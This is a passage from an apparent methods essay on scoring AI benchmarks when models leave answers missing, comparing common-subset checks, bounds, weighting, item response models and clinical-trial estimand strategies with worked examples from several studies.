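The treatment of missing diagnoses also affects the study's best-known finding. *Multimodal large language models versus physicians for real-world inpatient diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), in a version submitted to the journal JMIR AI in August, reports that all ten models scored above the ward doctors on average, with a bootstrap probability of more than 99.9%. Each model's average covers only the patients it diagnosed. All ten models also score above the ward doctors on the common subset, where the lowest model scores are 2.87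 and the ward doctors score 2.50. If a missing diagnosis gets the lowest mark, however, neither Claude model scores above the ward doctors. The abstract lists non-response among the reasons to test the models next on patients as they are treated.

Press coverage left out the answer rates. Medical Brief's *SA doctors beaten by AI in hospital study* reported in May that GPT-5.1 did best, Claude 4.1 did worst, and every model outdid the ward's doctors. The ranking was fair to Claude 4.1, which came last on the cases it answered and joint last on the cases every model answered. But the article did not mention that both Claude models gave no answer for a third of the patients.

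Rerunning the same models through Anthropic can no longer fill most of the gaps. According to its *Model deprecations*, Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026 and Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, and requests to retired models fail. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement dates, so the models may stay available longer there. Anthropic's newer models could accept the larger records, but their diagnoses wouldn't show how Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4.5 would have done on the patients missing from their results.

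## What the check cannot show

If scores barely move on the common subset, that alone does not show that the missing answers did no harm and that the original comparison was fair. The researchers in the Johannesburg hospital study drew this conclusion, which may well be true in their case but needs further support.

### The model with the gaps

For the model with the most missing answers, the check can compare a score with itself. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, the common subset was exactly the set of patients for whom Claude 4.1 Opus gave an answer, so its score had to stay at 2.87 regardless of how it would have done on the other 105 patients.

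Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) were reassured by the same kind of result in *MultivationBench*, a benchmark of 16,092 questions about why characters in illustrated stories act as they do. One of the eight models, Phi-3.5-Vision, couldn't take in enough images for the long stories. It got 29.10% exactly right, both on all the questions it answered and on the 14,180 that all eight models answered. The researchers took this to mean that the missing stories did not change its relative position. But if Phi-3.5's gaps alone determined which questions were left out, both scores covered the same questions and couldn't have differed.

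The check is more informative about models that answered everything, because it shows how their scores would change without the cases another model left unanswered. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which diagnosed all 300 hospital patients, scored 3.24 overall and 3.20 on the patients Opus also diagnosed.

To apply this to Opus, one has to assume that the excluded cases would have changed its average by about as much as they changed the other models' averages. In the earlier notation, where $S$ and $E$ are a model's averages on the common and excluded cases and $U$ is the unknown average on its missing ones, the assumption for model $m$ is:

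$$U_m - S_m \approx \text{average of } (E_j - S_j) \text{ over the other models } j$$

In the hospital study, these differences average 0.06 for the eight models outside the Claude family and range from −0.16 to 0.16. If the difference for Opus were in that range, its score over all 300 patients would be between 2.81 and 2.93. The four lowest models have published scores between 2.87 and 2.93, so Opus could be last or level with the best of the four.

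Opus may also fall outside that range. Its patient-by-patient scores had the weakest correlation with those of the other models. Its scores also fell more on difficult cases. It scored 0.34 points lower on the Discordant patients than on the Balanced ones, while the other nine models scored between 0.13 and 0.25 lower. With about 100 patients in each group, some of the difference could be chance. A model with a low image cap may also perform poorly with many images, in which case models with higher caps are a poor guide to its scores.

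The differences between models can be much larger than in the hospital study. If the other seven models in *MultivationBench* answered every question, their published scores imply that Llama 4 Scout scored 7.4 points lower on the excluded questions than on the common ones, Grok-4.1-Fast scored 6.4 points lower, and Phi-4 scored the same on both. It isn't clear which of these models Phi-3.5 would have resembled.

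Phi-3.5's sixth place on this measure does look safe, but for a different reason. Only 12% of its answers are missing, so it would change places with a neighbour only if it had got less than about 8% or more than 39% of the questions with missing answers right.

### How large a difference could go unnoticed

Even for the models that answered the excluded cases, a small change in score doesn't show that those cases were equally hard. The sample may be too small to reveal a difference. If marks on the five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference between 105 excluded cases and 195 common ones is:

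$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{105}+\frac{1}{195}} \approx 0.12$$

The 95% margin is therefore about ±0.24 points. In the hospital study's ranking of ten models, eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models are 0.11 points or less, and the ninth is 0.24.

A standard deviation of 1 is a reasonable guess, though slightly high. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) found about 0.88 for listeners' five-point ratings, and the uncertainty the hospital researchers gave for their scores implies a similar figure. A standard deviation of 0.88 would make the margin ±0.21.

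This margin applies to the difference in difficulty, only part of which would affect a model's overall score. Opus has no answer for 35% of the patients, so if those patients were 0.24 points harder for it than the rest, its answered-only score would be about 0.08 points too high. That error would still be larger than seven of the nine gaps between neighbouring models.

An evaluator who wants to show that two averages are practically the same needs an equivalence test. Usually, the evaluator first sets the largest difference that would not matter, then checks that the whole 90% interval for the measured difference falls within that limit. In the audio study, the limit was 0.25 points and the measured difference was 0.115, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.229. The two systems therefore passed as equivalent, even though the whole interval was above zero and one system was probably slightly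 better.

The choice of limit is open to argument, and *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids it by reporting the smallest limit that the data would pass. For the hospital data, that is:

$$|E-S| + 1.645 \times \text{SE}$$

With a standard deviation of 1, the result ranges from about 0.24 points for o4-mini to 0.36 for GPT-5 Mini and Grok. The study can rule out large differences in difficulty between the two sets of patients, but not smaller differences that could still reorder closely ranked models.

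Ruling those out would take a much larger study. The researchers would have needed about 3,800 patients, split the same way, to have an 80% chance of showing that the two sets differ by less than 0.1 points, assuming there is no true difference.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives similar estimates for testing whether a compressed model matches the original. Showing that their accuracy is within two points takes 2,164 questions on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but 749 on GPQA, a harder science test. Fewer are needed on GPQA because the two versions' results differ on 4.8% of its questions, compared with 14.0% on MMLU. Pairing the two versions' answers to each question reduces the number of questions needed, but an evaluator can't pair common cases with excluded ones this way, because no case belongs to both groups.

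### A subset that depends on who is compared

The common subset depends on which models are compared as well as on the benchmark. If each model's unanswered cases are independent of the others', the share of cases that all of them answered is the product of their answer rates. If cases go unanswered because of size limits, and every case that fits within a smaller limit also fits within the larger ones, the share equals the lowest answer rate.

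| Answer rate of every model | 10 models, independent gaps | 20 models, independent gaps | Any number, nested gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 99% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 95% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 90% |

The hospital study is close to the nested case. If its ten models had skipped patients independently of one another, their answer rates would have left about 105 patients that every model answered, instead of 195.

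In the language and literature benchmark by Foster and colleagues, the blanks were close to independent across models. The 17 models left 41 blanks on 39 questions. Only 1% of the replies were blank, but excluding every question with a blank removed 17% of the questions. That left 197 of the 236 questions, the same number that would have remained if the blanks had been independent.

More than half of those blanks (22) came from one model, Ministral 3 14B Base, which scored only about 3%. Leaving it out of the comparison would have restored at least 20 questions. Blanks from a very weak model therefore affected which questions were used to compare the best ones.

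Restricting the comparison to questions every model answered widened the lead at the top. In the main comparison of 222 questions, where blanks counted as zero, Claude Fable 5 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 7.9 points. On the 187 questions left after the restriction, it led by 10.1. Fable gained partly because its own blanks no longer counted against it. Gemini had no blanks, but the restriction removed 35 questions on which it had averaged about 70%, compared with 63.4% on the other 187. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction drops a good answer whenever another model left the question blank. The first eight places stayed the same.

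Evaluators can keep the shared subset large by leaving out models, but the result then covers fewer models. Karpinska and colleagues left out all the open-weight models because including them would have reduced the subset to just over 100 pairs of claims about novels. But Gemma-10M had answered all 1,001 pairs, so including it would not have shrunk the subset, whereas Phi-3-mini had answered only 247 with the standard prompt.

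Hung had to exclude more, dropping three of the eight models (Claude, Hermes and Llama) in the study of AI preferences. Among the other five, 87.6% of the variation specific to individual models depended on the prompt format. When Hung left out each of the five in turn, this figure stayed between 78.4% and 92.5%. The result therefore doesn't depend on any one of those five, but the check can't show how including the three dropped models would have changed it. Hung rightly describes every estimate as conditional on their removal.

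### When models skip particular content

Comparing models only on cases they all answered ensures that their averages cover the same material, but that material may not be representative if models avoid certain subjects or users.

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Framing the Narrative*, which tests whether models adapt their political answers to the person asking. They wrote 2,700 short user profiles that varied in political ideology, race, gender, age and education. They put each profile before survey questions on topics such as abortion, immigration and gun control, which the model answered on a five-point scale. Their main measure was the gap between a model's answers to liberal users and its answers to conservative users.

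Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating for only 59% of these prompts, even after retries. Most of the other replies discussed the issue without giving a rating, and a higher token limit didn't help. Usable ratings were missing for 47% of prompts with conservative users and 37% with liberal ones.

The researchers found a gap of 1.06 points between liberal and conservative users across all the ratings Gemini gave. The gap fell to 0.90 when they kept only the questions Gemini had answered for both a liberal and a conservative user who were otherwise identical.

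The 0.90 figure covers only the questions that Gemini rated for both kinds of user. These are at most 53% of the pairs, because Gemini answered only 53% of the prompts from conservative users. Its answers to the other questions might have shown a larger gap or none, so it would be a mistake to treat 0.90 as the corrected figure. The researchers decided that matching could not solve the problem and dropped Gemini from this part of the study. That seems right, since the shift of 0.16 points showed that the missing answers mattered but not what the true figure was.

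They kept Claude Haiku 5.5, whose estimate changed less after matching, from 0.615 to 0.579. But on the first attempt Haiku refused 72% of the prompts about abortion and 2.5% of those about the war in Ukraine. Even after retries, 21% of its pairs were missing.

The retries also provide rare direct evidence about missing answers. Among the answers that Haiku first refused to give but gave on a retry, the gap was only 0.472. If the answers it never gave were similar, both published estimates are somewhat too high. This is only weak evidence, because the answers recovered on a retry may cover a different mix of topics.

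An estimate that barely changes after matching may still be far from the true value. For Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller, older model in the study, the gap was 0.468 before matching and 0.460 after, although a quarter of its pairs were missing. The true gap could lie anywhere between −0.20 and 1.11, depending on what the missing answers would have been. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues say that matching "cannot determine what the remaining non-responses would have contained".

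Matching is much safer when few responses are missing and the cause is external to the models. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, for example, eight of the nine missing responses were rate-limit errors on a single model.

Restricting scores to answered cases can also hide that a model refuses one group more often than another. Llama 4 Scout at first refused 13.5% of the prompts from conservative users and 3.1% of those from liberal users. A user who gets no answer may care more about that than about a small shift in tone, but a score based only on answers leaves refusals out. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) makes this argument about tests for bias. Even an accurate judge who reads one polite refusal at a time can't tell that one group gets more of them. An evaluator has to compare answer rates between groups to see the pattern.

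### The long inputs drop out

Size limits remove the largest cases, which are often the reason for running the benchmark. A hospital that wants help with complicated scans would learn little from the hospital study's common subset, because it leaves out the patients with the most images.

The problem is worse for the benchmark of whole novels, which tests how models handle long texts. Its books average about 127,000 tokens, just under the GPT models' limit, so the common subset leaves out the books that exceed it. Two models that score equally on the shorter books could still differ widely on a book of 300,000 tokens.

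*MultivationBench* has the same difficulty. Chung and colleagues built it to test whether a model can revise its view of a character as a story develops, but the common subset leaves out questions whose stories had too many images for Phi-3.5 to process.

### Designs that would answer more

The most direct remedy is to run the missing cases once the limit is raised. Anthropic's image cap is now high enough for nearly all the hospital's patients, but the company has retired the two Claude models in the study, so the missing cases cannot be run on them.

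The researchers could still test the assumption behind the check by having a newer model diagnose all 300 patients, then comparing its average on the 195 common cases with its average on the 105 excluded ones. If the difference were close to the 0.06 found for the other companies' models, it would be more plausible that the older Claude models would have followed the same pattern.

If a limit remains, an evaluator can split the input. A model could read a patient's scans in batches of up to 100 images, take notes on each batch, and make a diagnosis from the notes. The largest record in the hospital study has 1,272 images and would need 13 batches. This tests the splitting method along with the model, which might miss a connection between two batches. To measure the effect of splitting, the evaluator should also split some cases that fit in one request and compare the diagnoses with and without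 splitting. The effect might still be larger on the records that need splitting, because they have more images.

Another option is to reduce the input to what the model can accept. Phi-3.5 could answer questions about the long stories in *MultivationBench* when given only the text. It got 17.7% of those exactly right, the same as for medium-length stories and slightly more than for short ones (16.7%). So length alone doesn't seem to have hurt it, at least without the images. Unlike the unchanged score of 29.10%, this result is evidence about the model itself.

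The easiest improvement is to report scores by input size, which needs no new model calls. Chung and colleagues also did this. The table gives the percentage of questions each model got exactly right with both text and images.

| Model | Short stories (up to 5 images) | Medium (6 to 9) | Long (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 34.3 | 42.2 | 40.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 31.6 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 32.5 | 33.8 | 31.3 |
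| Grok-4.1-Fast | 31.3 | 33.0 | 31.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.3 | 32.6 | 31.3 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 25.6 | 29.7 | – |
| o4-mini | 26.9 | 27.5 | 25.1 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B | 11.2 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

The table now shows that Phi-3.5 has no score for long stories. It also shows that length affects models differently. Phi-4 scored 6.1 points higher on long stories than on short ones, while Nemotron scored 5.0 points lower. All seven models with a score for long stories did slightly worse on them than on medium ones.

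Those drops are at most 2.5 points, much smaller than the 6.4 and 7.4 points that Grok and Scout appear to have lost on the excluded questions. The excluded questions therefore can't be a typical sample of those about long stories. They may come mostly from late in the stories, where a model has to take in the most images. Grouping the questions by the number of images the model actually received would test this.

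Grouping cases by size is useful only if each group has enough cases. In the hospital study, splitting the 300 patients into two groups leaves a margin of about ±0.24 points, and more groups would widen it. With so few patients, it would be better to plot each model's marks against the number of images and fit a single trend, using the models that diagnosed nearly every patient.

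## Counting missing answers as wrong, bounding them or weighting for them

The common-subset check drops every case that any model left blank. Other methods keep those cases and replace each missing mark with a zero, a range of possible marks, or an estimate based on the answers the models gave.

### Counting a missing answer as wrong

The all-cases score gives every missing answer a zero. This involves no guesswork if the aim is to measure how often a user got a correct answer under that provider's limits and the evaluator's settings. The reason an answer is missing doesn't matter for this purpose, because a patient whose record exceeded the image cap still got no diagnosis.

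The score can mislead readers who take it as a measure of ability, because it also depends on what the provider allows. Evaluators can reduce this problem by treating missing answers differently according to their cause. In *Semantic Apertures*, Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026) tested whether models recognise an object from its outline, wiped into a fogged mirror that shows an unrelated scene. They counted invalid outputs as wrong but left technical failures as missing. They compared GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash on the 498 of 500 images that had a full set of scored responses from both models. Luna recognised 51.6% of the objects and Gemini 79.3%. The two missing images could change either score by less than half a percentage point.

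This rule seems sensible, but it works only if the evaluator knows why each answer is missing. In nilenso's logs of coding agents, either the model or the test setup could cause a timeout.

Counting missing answers as wrong, which evaluators often call "conservative", is conservative for a single model's score but not for one model's lead over another. If the leading model answered nearly everything, counting the other model's missing answers as wrong widens the lead, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5 over GPT-5 on SWE-Bench Pro.

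Counting missing answers as wrong also requires a score that means "wrong". Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured the gap between a model's political answers to liberal and conservative users, and no rating on their five-point scale could represent a refusal. Even where a zero is available, using it treats a missing answer the same as a wrong one, while a benchmark that penalises wrong answers would score the two differently.

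### The dispute over unreadable heart scans

Medical researchers argued about the same choice more than a decade ago for coronary CT angiography, a scan for narrowed heart arteries. Researchers check the scan's accuracy against conventional angiography, in which a doctor threads a catheter to the heart. Some CT scans are unreadable, often because of calcium in the artery walls.

Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012), in *A 3-by-2 Table with an Intention-to-Diagnose Approach*, found 120 eligible studies, which handled unreadable scans in very different ways. Only 26 of them, with 2,298 patients, reported enough detail for a re-analysis. The team counted every unreadable scan as a missed case if the patient had the disease and as a false alarm if not.

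Sensitivity, the share of diseased patients that the test detects, fell from 98.2% to 92.7%. The abstract doesn't give specificity, the share of healthy patients that the test clears, but its other figures imply a fall from about 89% to 79%. Schuetz and colleagues recommended their rule, saying it gives a more realistic picture of what the test can do.

Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, replied that the rule makes the test look worse than it is. They reanalysed the same 26 studies five ways.

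| Treatment of unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Counted as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Counted as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Counted as wrong | 91.7% | 76.2% |
| Modelled as missing at random | 98.0% | 87.5% |

They also simulated a test with a known sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 90%, made some results unreadable, and generated 5,000 meta-analyses of 30 studies for each of three patterns of missing results. When one result in ten was unreadable, whether or not the patient had the disease, counting these results as wrong put sensitivity 12.6% and specificity 11.9% below their true values. The 95% intervals for specificity almost never contained the true value. Leaving out the unreadable results gave estimates within 0.3% of the true values.

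When healthy patients had unreadable results twice as often as diseased ones, sensitivity and specificity were still right after those results were left out. But the estimated share of patients with the disease was 9.6% too high, because a larger share of the healthy patients had been excluded. Similarly, if a model skips questions in one subject more often than in another, its accuracy within each subject may be right while its overall average is off.

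The simulations don't settle the dispute about the real scans. In all three patterns, Ma and colleagues made the results missing at random given the patient's disease status. Leaving out the missing results gives the right sensitivity and specificity under that assumption, so the simulations were bound to favour leaving them out. But if heavy calcium makes some real scans unreadable and would also have led doctors to misread them, leaving them out makes the test look more accurate than it is.

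But the table also shows a weakness in counting every unreadable scan as wrong. To get the 91.7%, a doctor would have to send home the diseased patients with unreadable scans and send the healthy ones for the catheter test. No policy could be wrong every time like this, because a doctor who can't read a scan doesn't know whether the patient is diseased. A cautious doctor would probably send all such patients for the catheter test, which amounts to counting their scans as positive. This keeps sensitivity at 98.1% and lowers only specificity.

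A later review, *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, still recommends counting unreadable results against the test to avoid overestimating its accuracy. It also advises authors to report positive, negative and unreadable results separately, which lets readers apply whichever rule they prefer.

### Bounds

Bounds avoid any assumption about the missing answers. If a model got $k$ of $n$ cases right and left $u$ unanswered, its score on all $n$ cases must lie in this range:

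$$\left[\frac{k}{n},\ \frac{k+u}{n}\right]$$

The lower end of the range is the all-cases score, and the width is the share of missing answers. At high effort on ARC-AGI-1, o3 returned answers to 37 of 100 tasks and solved about 30, so its range is 30% to 93%. Its range at medium effort is 53% to 60%, which lies inside the high-effort range, so we can't tell from the bounds whether the extra effort helped. If we assume that o3 would have done no better on the missing tasks than on the ones it answered, the top of its high-effort range falls only to 82%.

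The same method works for graded marks. In the Johannesburg hospital study, where marks run from 1 to 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had no diagnosis for 103 of 300 patients. Its score on all 300 could be between 2.42 and 3.80. The ward doctors scored 2.50 and the best model 3.35, so Sonnet could be worse than the doctors or better than every other model.

For the lead of model 1 over model 2, the extremes come from giving one model all its missing answers and the other none:

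$$\left[\frac{k_1-k_2-u_2}{n},\ \frac{k_1+u_1-k_2}{n}\right]$$

In nilenso's logs, this puts Sonnet 4.5 anywhere from 7.3 points behind GPT-5 to 9.0 points ahead. To reach the lower figure, GPT-5 would have to resolve all 107 of its missing tasks and Sonnet none of its 12. Since nobody would expect that, it is often more useful to calculate how well a model would have to do on its missing cases to change the result, which statisticians call a tipping-point analysis. Here, GPT-5 would have had to resolve 54 of its missing tasks to match Sonnet.

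Bounds are most useful when few answers are missing. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested how well nine language models predict individual people's survey answers, including whether they predict better when given more information about the person. The researchers gave each model six kinds of profile, ranging from basic demographics to earlier survey answers plus a personal description. They compared every pair of profiles for each model in two repetitions, for a total of 270 comparisons.

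Each prediction had an error between 0 and 1. The main analysis compared each pair of profiles only on questions where the model gave a valid answer with both. In 117 of the 270 comparisons, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

The team then returned to the full set of questions and gave each missing prediction an error of 0 or 1, first to make the difference as small as possible (the lower bound) and then as large as possible (the upper bound). To allow for chance, they resampled the 430 people 500 times and took the low end of the lower bound and the high end of the upper bound. For 15 of the 117 differences, this wider range no longer excluded zero.

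This happened with Mistral Small. Adding survey history and a summarised personal description to its demographic profiles raised its average error by 0.015 in the first repetition. The bounds for that increase were 0.008 to 0.019, so the missing answers alone couldn't have reversed it. Once the researchers included chance, the range widened to −0.005 to 0.032, which includes zero. The width of the bounds implies that the shares of missing answers for the two profiles add up to only about 1%, but that was enough to matter because the effect was so small. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same information cut the error by 0.047, and the range that included chance stayed well below zero.

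Missing answers alone could have reversed the direction of only a few results, since the bounds without resampling included zero in just 14 of the 270 comparisons. These bounds cover the 430 people in the analysis, but not the 82 the researchers had already dropped because a check found faults in their summarised profiles.

Evaluators can sometimes narrow the bounds by recovering answers. Chidichimo and colleagues improved the script that reads the models' replies and recovered 2,179 answers that the earlier version had rejected, 2,119 of them from Mistral.

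Unlike ARC Prize, they also set a minimum answer rate. For most estimates, at least 90% of a model's answers had to be valid, both overall and on each question. Gemma 4 31B fell below this minimum on the personality item "Tell the truth". Of its 512 responses, 478 were requests for a phrase to rate, apparently because the model treated the item as an instruction. Bounds for that item would have covered nearly the whole scale, so the team published no estimate for the set of traits that included it.

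### Weighting the answers that arrived

Inverse-probability weighting makes the answered cases stand in for similar cases that the model didn't answer. The evaluator estimates the chance $\hat p_{mi}$ that model $m$ answers a case like $i$, based on recorded features such as length, and then divides each answer's weight by that chance:

$$\text{weighted}_m = \frac{\sum_i r_{mi}\,s_{mi}/\hat p_{mi}}{\sum_i r_{mi}/\hat p_{mi}}$$

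Here is an invented example with 200 patient records.

| Records | Cases | Answered | Right | Weight of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 100 | 80 | 1 |
| Long | 100 | 25 | 10 | 4 |

The answered-only score is 90 out of 125, or 72%, because most of the answers are for short records. With weighting, each long record the model answered counts four times, and the score becomes (80 + 4 × 10) / 200 = 60%. This is what the model would have scored if it had also got 40% of the missing long records right.

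Weighting assumes that the long records the model finished are representative of all the long ones, which is the missing-at-random assumption. If the model finished those 25 because they were the simplest, 40% is too high and so is the weighted score. Weighting also reduces precision. The 125 answers carry about as much information as 80 equally weighted ones, and the loss grows quickly as the answer rate falls. If the model had answered only two long records, each would count 50 times, and changing the mark on one of them would move the score by 25 points.

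If a size limit blocks every long record, weighting fails because the chance of an answer for those records is zero and their weight would be one divided by zero. A script given only the answered cases may not report a problem. It would give every short record a weight of 1 and return a score of 80%, which covers only the short records.

In the hospital study, Claude 4.1 Opus answered for none of the 105 excluded patients, so there are no answers from that group to weight. Sonnet answered for two of them, and each of those answers would have to represent more than 50 patients.

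Weighting is more plausible when calls fail for technical reasons, as they did in *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026). The study gave 16 models tasks in two parts, each from a different subject, and let them answer, use a tool or pass the question on. It measured how often a model answered wrongly on its own in subjects where it was weak. Wang compared this rate when the model decided for itself with the rate when an outside program made it pass on questions in its weak subjects. In this part of the study, API failures left 28% of the task parts without a result.

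| Treatment of missing results | Failure rate, model decides | Failure rate, outside program | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 64.5% | 18.9% | 72.9% |
| Counted as failures | 70.6% | 34.9% | 55.5% |
| Weighted | 64.6% | 18.9% | 72.9% |
| Bounds ("moderate") | – | – | 12.3% to 77.8% |

The reductions differ slightly from what the two average rates would give, probably because Wang averaged each model's own reduction.

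Weighting changed the result by only 0.03 points, although Wang's tests suggested that the failures were not completely random. So the recorded features may help predict which calls failed, but correcting for them hardly changes the size of the reduction. The small change is no evidence about factors Wang didn't record. The bounds show how much those factors could matter, but they are not the widest possible, since Wang labels them "moderate".

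The 55.5% figure looks too low. Wang defines a failure as a wrong answer that the model gave without help, so handing over a question doesn't count as one. A dropped connection isn't a wrong answer either, so it shouldn't count as a failure. The true reduction is probably closer to 73%, if the calls failed for reasons unrelated to how the model would have behaved.

It is unclear how much data is missing. Elsewhere, Wang reports that API calls failed for 3% to 4% of the records from the models kept in the study. Wang excluded two other models, one of which failed on every call. If the 28% includes calls to those two models, the bounds and the 55.5% may overstate the problem for the models that were kept.

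### Item response models

Psychologists who design exams have another way to compare people who answered different questions. An item response model estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is at the same time. In the version that Qu and colleagues use for language models, the chance that model $m$ gets case $i$ right is:

$$P(s_{mi}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_i\theta_m+b_i)}}$$

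Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is how easy the case is, and $a_i$ is how sharply the case separates strong models from weak ones. The evaluator fits these numbers to the existing marks and ignores the empty cells. A model that answered only easy cases and got 80% right therefore receives a lower ability estimate than one that got 80% right on hard cases, even though their answered-only scores are equal.

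This correction works if answers are missing at random. Qu and colleagues tested it on simulated tables, typically with 1,000 models and 1,000 cases, and removed up to 80% of the marks. When they removed marks completely at random, their method and most of the others recovered the models' abilities about equally well, and all of the methods got worse as more marks went missing.

Results were similar for answers missing at random, but this was an easy test. The later a model or case appeared in the table, the more likely its answers were to be missing, but the simulation had assigned ability and difficulty without regard to position. Hard cases were therefore no more likely to be missing than easy ones. This is more like a script running out of quota near the end of a shuffled benchmark than a size limit removing complicated records.

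The results differed in the simulation that deleted every wrong answer to some of the cases. The standard software package, mirt, returned no estimates, while the researchers' own method still ranked the models well. mirt probably failed because those cases had only right answers left, so there was no way to estimate how hard they were from the data. It also failed on simulated tables with no missing answers when they had 2,000 or more cases.

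The good ranking in the simulation may not carry over to real comparisons, because the simulation deleted wrong answers from every model alike. The cases it left intact could still show which models were stronger. In a real comparison, one model may skip the questions it would get wrong while the others guess. That model's remaining answers would then be mostly right, and the fitting would overrate it, much as an answered-only score does.

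Small comparisons are also a problem. In the simulations, adding models improved the estimates for the cases, and adding cases improved the estimates for the models. The hospital study has 300 cases but only ten models, so each case's difficulty would be estimated from at most ten marks.

### How clinical trials choose

Drug trials have a formal procedure for this choice. The International Council for Harmonisation, a body of drug regulators and companies, adopted the guideline ICH E9(R1) in 2019. Under it, researchers should define the effect they want to measure before they pick a statistical method.

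The guideline deals mainly with events after the start of treatment that change what a later measurement means or prevent it from being taken. In a trial comparing two diabetes drugs, for example, some patients' blood sugar may rise so high that doctors give them an extra "rescue" medicine. The guideline describes five strategies for handling such events, and each has a rough equivalent for benchmarks.

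| Strategy | In the diabetes trial | On a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Measure final blood sugar, with or without rescue | Grade whatever answer the user ends up with, even from a fallback model |
| Composite | Count rescue as a failure | Count a non-answer as wrong |
| Hypothetical | Estimate blood sugar as if nobody had received rescue | Estimate the mark as if the limit had not applied |
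| While on treatment | Use measurements up to the rescue | Grade the unfinished work at the cut-off |
| Principal stratum | Compare patients who would need no rescue on either drug | Compare cases that every model would answer |

Counting the event as a failure makes sense if the event is itself a bad outcome. Needing rescue treatment suggests that the drug didn't work, and a timeout on a hard problem suggests that the model couldn't solve it in time. The same reasoning doesn't apply when a patient moves to another city or a server drops a call. The guideline allows one trial to use different strategies for different events. It also separates these events from missing data, meaning measurements that researchers wanted but failed to collect. Vadaei and colleagues similarly counted invalid outputs as wrong and left technical failures as missing.

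Researchers who use the hypothetical strategy must specify the conditions they are imagining, such as a cap of 600 images or no cap. Weighting and item response models can estimate the result under those conditions, but researchers still have to decide which scenario matters.

The principal stratum strategy is the hardest to carry out in a trial. Each patient usually takes only one of the drugs, so researchers can't see who would have managed without rescue on both. They also can't just compare the patients in each group who needed no rescue, because those who managed on the weaker drug may have been healthier to begin with. Comparing models by their scores on the questions each one answered has the same flaw.

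Benchmarks have an advantage here because every model receives every case, so an evaluator can see directly which cases all the models answered. Those cases make up the common subset. The subset is most stable when the causes of missing answers are fixed, such as an image cap. When the causes are partly random, a rerun would put some different cases in the subset.

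## When the model chooses not to answer

A model's reply of "I don't know" is part of the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure, unlike an answer that is accidentally missing because a server dropped the request.

A model that abstains well skips the questions it would have got wrong, which raises its answered-only score. An evaluator would want to correct for a rise caused by dropped calls, but a rise caused by abstentions partly reflects the model's skill. Content filter refusals don't show this skill, because they depend on the topic and not on whether the model knows the answer.

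### A test of 100 questions

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, Model A answers all of them and gets 60 right. Model B answers 50, gets 45 right, and responds "I don't know" to the other 50. Of the 50 questions that B answers, A gets 44 right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / not attempted | 60 / 40 / 0 | 45 / 5 / 50 |
| All-cases score | 60% | 45% |
| Answered-only score | 60% | 90% |
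| Common-subset score | 88% | 90% |
| Right answers minus wrong ones | 20 | 40 |

Model A answers 15 more questions correctly than model B, but B scores 20 points higher if each error subtracts a point. On the questions every model answered, their totals differ by one correct answer.

The common subset leaves out the other 50 questions, of which A got 16 right and 34 wrong, while B left them all blank. Someone playing a pub quiz would want the 16 extra right answers, but a pharmacist checking doses would not want the 34 wrong ones that come with them. If each error deducts $p$ points, A's total is $60-40p$ and B's is $45-5p$, so A is ahead when $p$ is below 3/7 (about 0.43) and B is ahead when it is above.

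The common subset also can't show whether B skipped the right questions. If B had answered the 50 it skipped, it might have got nearly all of them wrong, or it might have got 30 right, which would mean it abstained too often. A's low score on those questions (32%) suggests they were hard, but questions that are hard for A may not be hard for B. An evaluator could find out by rerunning B on them with an instruction to guess instead of abstaining.

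### Right, wrong and not attempted

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that separates abstentions from errors. Another language model compares each reply with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The paper's two main measures are, under other names, the all-cases score (the share of all questions that a model got right) and the answered-only score (the share of attempted questions that it got right).

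The two figures put GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024, in opposite orders.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 44.5% |

GPT-4o's last figure should probably be 38.6%, since 38.2 divided by 99.0 is 0.386, but Claude leads either way. Claude also leads if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.38 points.

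Either model could come first on the questions both attempted. Claude was right on 28.9% of all questions and GPT-4o on 38.2%. GPT-4o would lead on the shared questions if it was right on fewer than about 27% of those Claude skipped, because more than 28.9 percentage points of its score would then come from questions Claude attempted. That is plausible if Claude mostly skipped hard questions.

The choice of questions may also have hurt GPT-4o. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got it wrong.

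Wei and colleagues also combined their two figures into an F-score, the harmonic mean of the two. If $c$ is the share of all questions a model gets right and $a$ is the share it attempts, this simplifies to:

$$F = \frac{2c}{1+a}$$

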